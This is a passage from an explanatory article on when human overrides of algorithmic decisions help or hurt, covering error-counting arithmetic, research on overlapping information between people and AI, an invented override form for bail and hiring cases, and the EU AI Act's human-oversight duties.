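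#### Counting corrections

For yes-or-no decisions, the framework that Campagner and colleagues use reduces the question to counting cases. Suppose a model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and a judge on her own is right in 700. Both are right in 600 cases and both are wrong in 100. They disagree in the other 300, where the model is right in 200 and the judge in 100.

If the judge overrides the model in 60 of the 100 cases where only she is right and 40 of the 200 where only the model is right, the final decisions are correct in 800 + 60 − 40 = 820 cases, more than either gets right alone. If she overrides it in 90 of those 200 cases instead of 40, the total falls to 770. If both kinds of error are equally serious, overrides improve on the model only when more than half of them are right.

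This is possible even for a judge who is much less accurate than the model overall. But in an analysis of seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that a strong advantage for the algorithm could discourage people from correcting it, which they call the "dominance trap". As a model improves, people get less practice at recognising its remaining mistakes and may find it harder to trust their own judgement when they see one.

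#### Evidence that both already have

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains the mixed results by how much of the AI's information the person already has. In its mathematical model, a person gains from what the AI adds to her knowledge but loses some value by using the assistance imperfectly. The main imperfection it studies is the double counting seen in radiologists.

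A simpler calculation shows the same effect. Suppose a person has four equally reliable measurements of something and takes their average. An AI reports the average of its own measurements, and she combines the two averages as if they had none in common. If each measurement has an error variance of 1, the mean squared errors are:

| AI's measurements | Shared with the person | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
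|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 8 | None | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Even the weak AI helps the person when the two have no measurements in common, but it makes her perform slightly worse when she has both of its measurements. The strong AI helps her in both cases, but when it has all four of hers, it does better without her.

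Amin and colleagues find that with a moderate overlap, an AI can do harm while it is weak and help once it is strong enough. With a high overlap, giving the person the AI's advice is never best, so the choice is between the person alone and the AI alone. They also find that at any level of overlap, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. That conclusion assumes the AI gets better at using a fixed pool of sources. The outcome is less clear when people keep learning new facts about each case that the AI can't obtain.

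Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who doesn't know how accurate the AI is. If she did know, she could benefit from any useful information it added. Without that knowledge, she needs a way of using it that will help across the whole range of accuracy she thinks possible. They prove that one exists if the AI's predictions have at least some relationship to the truth and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as hers. If their errors do tend to coincide, she can be sure of a benefit only when

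γ < δ × (share of the variation in her predictions that is noise)

Here γ is the largest covariance between their errors that she considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth. If half the variation in her predictions is noise and δ is 0.2, γ must be below 0.1. The less noise in her predictions, the harder the condition is to meet.

Byun and Wilder found that people's errors on forecasting and social-science questions tended to coincide with those of language models. Telling the language model to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced this overlap but didn't consistently remove it. Private information can help, because a judge who knows that a defendant has lost his housing won't share a model's error that comes from not knowing this.

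### An override form for a bail case and a hiring case

These findings suggest that someone who wants to override a model should have to name a fact and check whether the model already uses it. The form below is an invented example. The bail case uses Kentucky's 2011 checklist, which *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reprints with its point values.

The defendant has a pending case (7 points), an earlier missed hearing (2), a misdemeanour conviction (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and no verified means of support (1). His 14 points put him just inside the high-risk category. The job applicant scored low because the model did not detect a required skill on her résumé.

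| | Bail | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact** | He missed the earlier hearing because he was having an emergency operation | She used the employer's scheduling software for three years, when it had another name |
| **Source** | A hospital letter, which his lawyer showed the court | The applicant, by telephone. Her former manager confirmed it |
| **Does the model already count it?** | It counts the missed hearing but not the reason | It counts the skill but doesn't recognise the old name |
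| **Expected direction** | Less likely to miss court. No clear effect on new arrests | Better able to do the job |
| **Suggested change** | Remove 2 points, which makes him moderate-risk | Treat the skill as present and recalculate the score |
| **Decision** | No money bail | Interview |
| **Later check** | Does he attend his hearings? | How does she do on a practical test and, if hired, after six months? |
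| **If the reason recurs** | Record whether a missed hearing had a medical cause | Add the old name to the model's list of skills |

"Flight risk" was enough for an override in Kentucky, but it would not be enough on this form because it is a conclusion without a supporting fact. If the judge wrote "uses drugs", the form would show her that the checklist had already added 2 points for drug use. She could still report a recent relapse, which the checklist doesn't cover.

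US federal probation officers already justify discretionary overrides in writing, so the form mainly adds the check for double counting and the later review. A court's form would also need a separate space for reasons unrelated to risk, such as the defendant's care of a small child, so that reviewers don't mistake leniency given for those reasons for a wrong prediction about risk.

The model's developers can correct the software's name immediately, because they don't need outcome data to know that two names refer to the same product. The medical reason requires more evidence, so reviewers would compare the later attendance of defendants who had missed a hearing for medical reasons with that of others with the same score. They would need about 100 such defendants for even a rough estimate, so small courts would have to pool their forms.

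The forms alone would give a biased sample, because they include a fact only when someone thought it justified an override. Other judges may have heard the same excuse and ignored it. To find those cases, pretrial officers could ask a random tenth of defendants who missed a hearing why they missed it, and record the answer whatever the judge decides. The answers would also show how common the excuse is and how often people can prove it.

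A judge with a full list of cases may accept a score she knows is wrong if the form takes 20 minutes, but she may go back to writing "flight risk" if it takes only a few seconds. A court could start by asking her for the fact, the source and the check for double counting, and have staff fill in the outcome later.

### What the law requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants and some tools that assess the risk of reoffending. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

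- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt or stop it safely

Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

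These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compares what 41 such policies expect of human overseers with research on how people use algorithms. He concludes that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because a human overseer reassures the public and gives the agency someone to blame.

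Many overrides in bail and probation made predictions worse, which supports much of this criticism. But Allegheny County's staff, who had other records and experience of working without a score, often made up for the software fault. The ability to oversee an algorithm may therefore depend heavily on working conditions. A judge who has been told about automation bias still needs the list of features the algorithm uses and time to question the defendant.

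Green proposes requiring a government agency to justify its use of an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and letting the public review both before the agency goes ahead. A court could gather such evidence for the override form by using it in a random half of cases for a year. It would then compare missed hearings, new arrests and detention between the two halves before deciding whether to keep the form.
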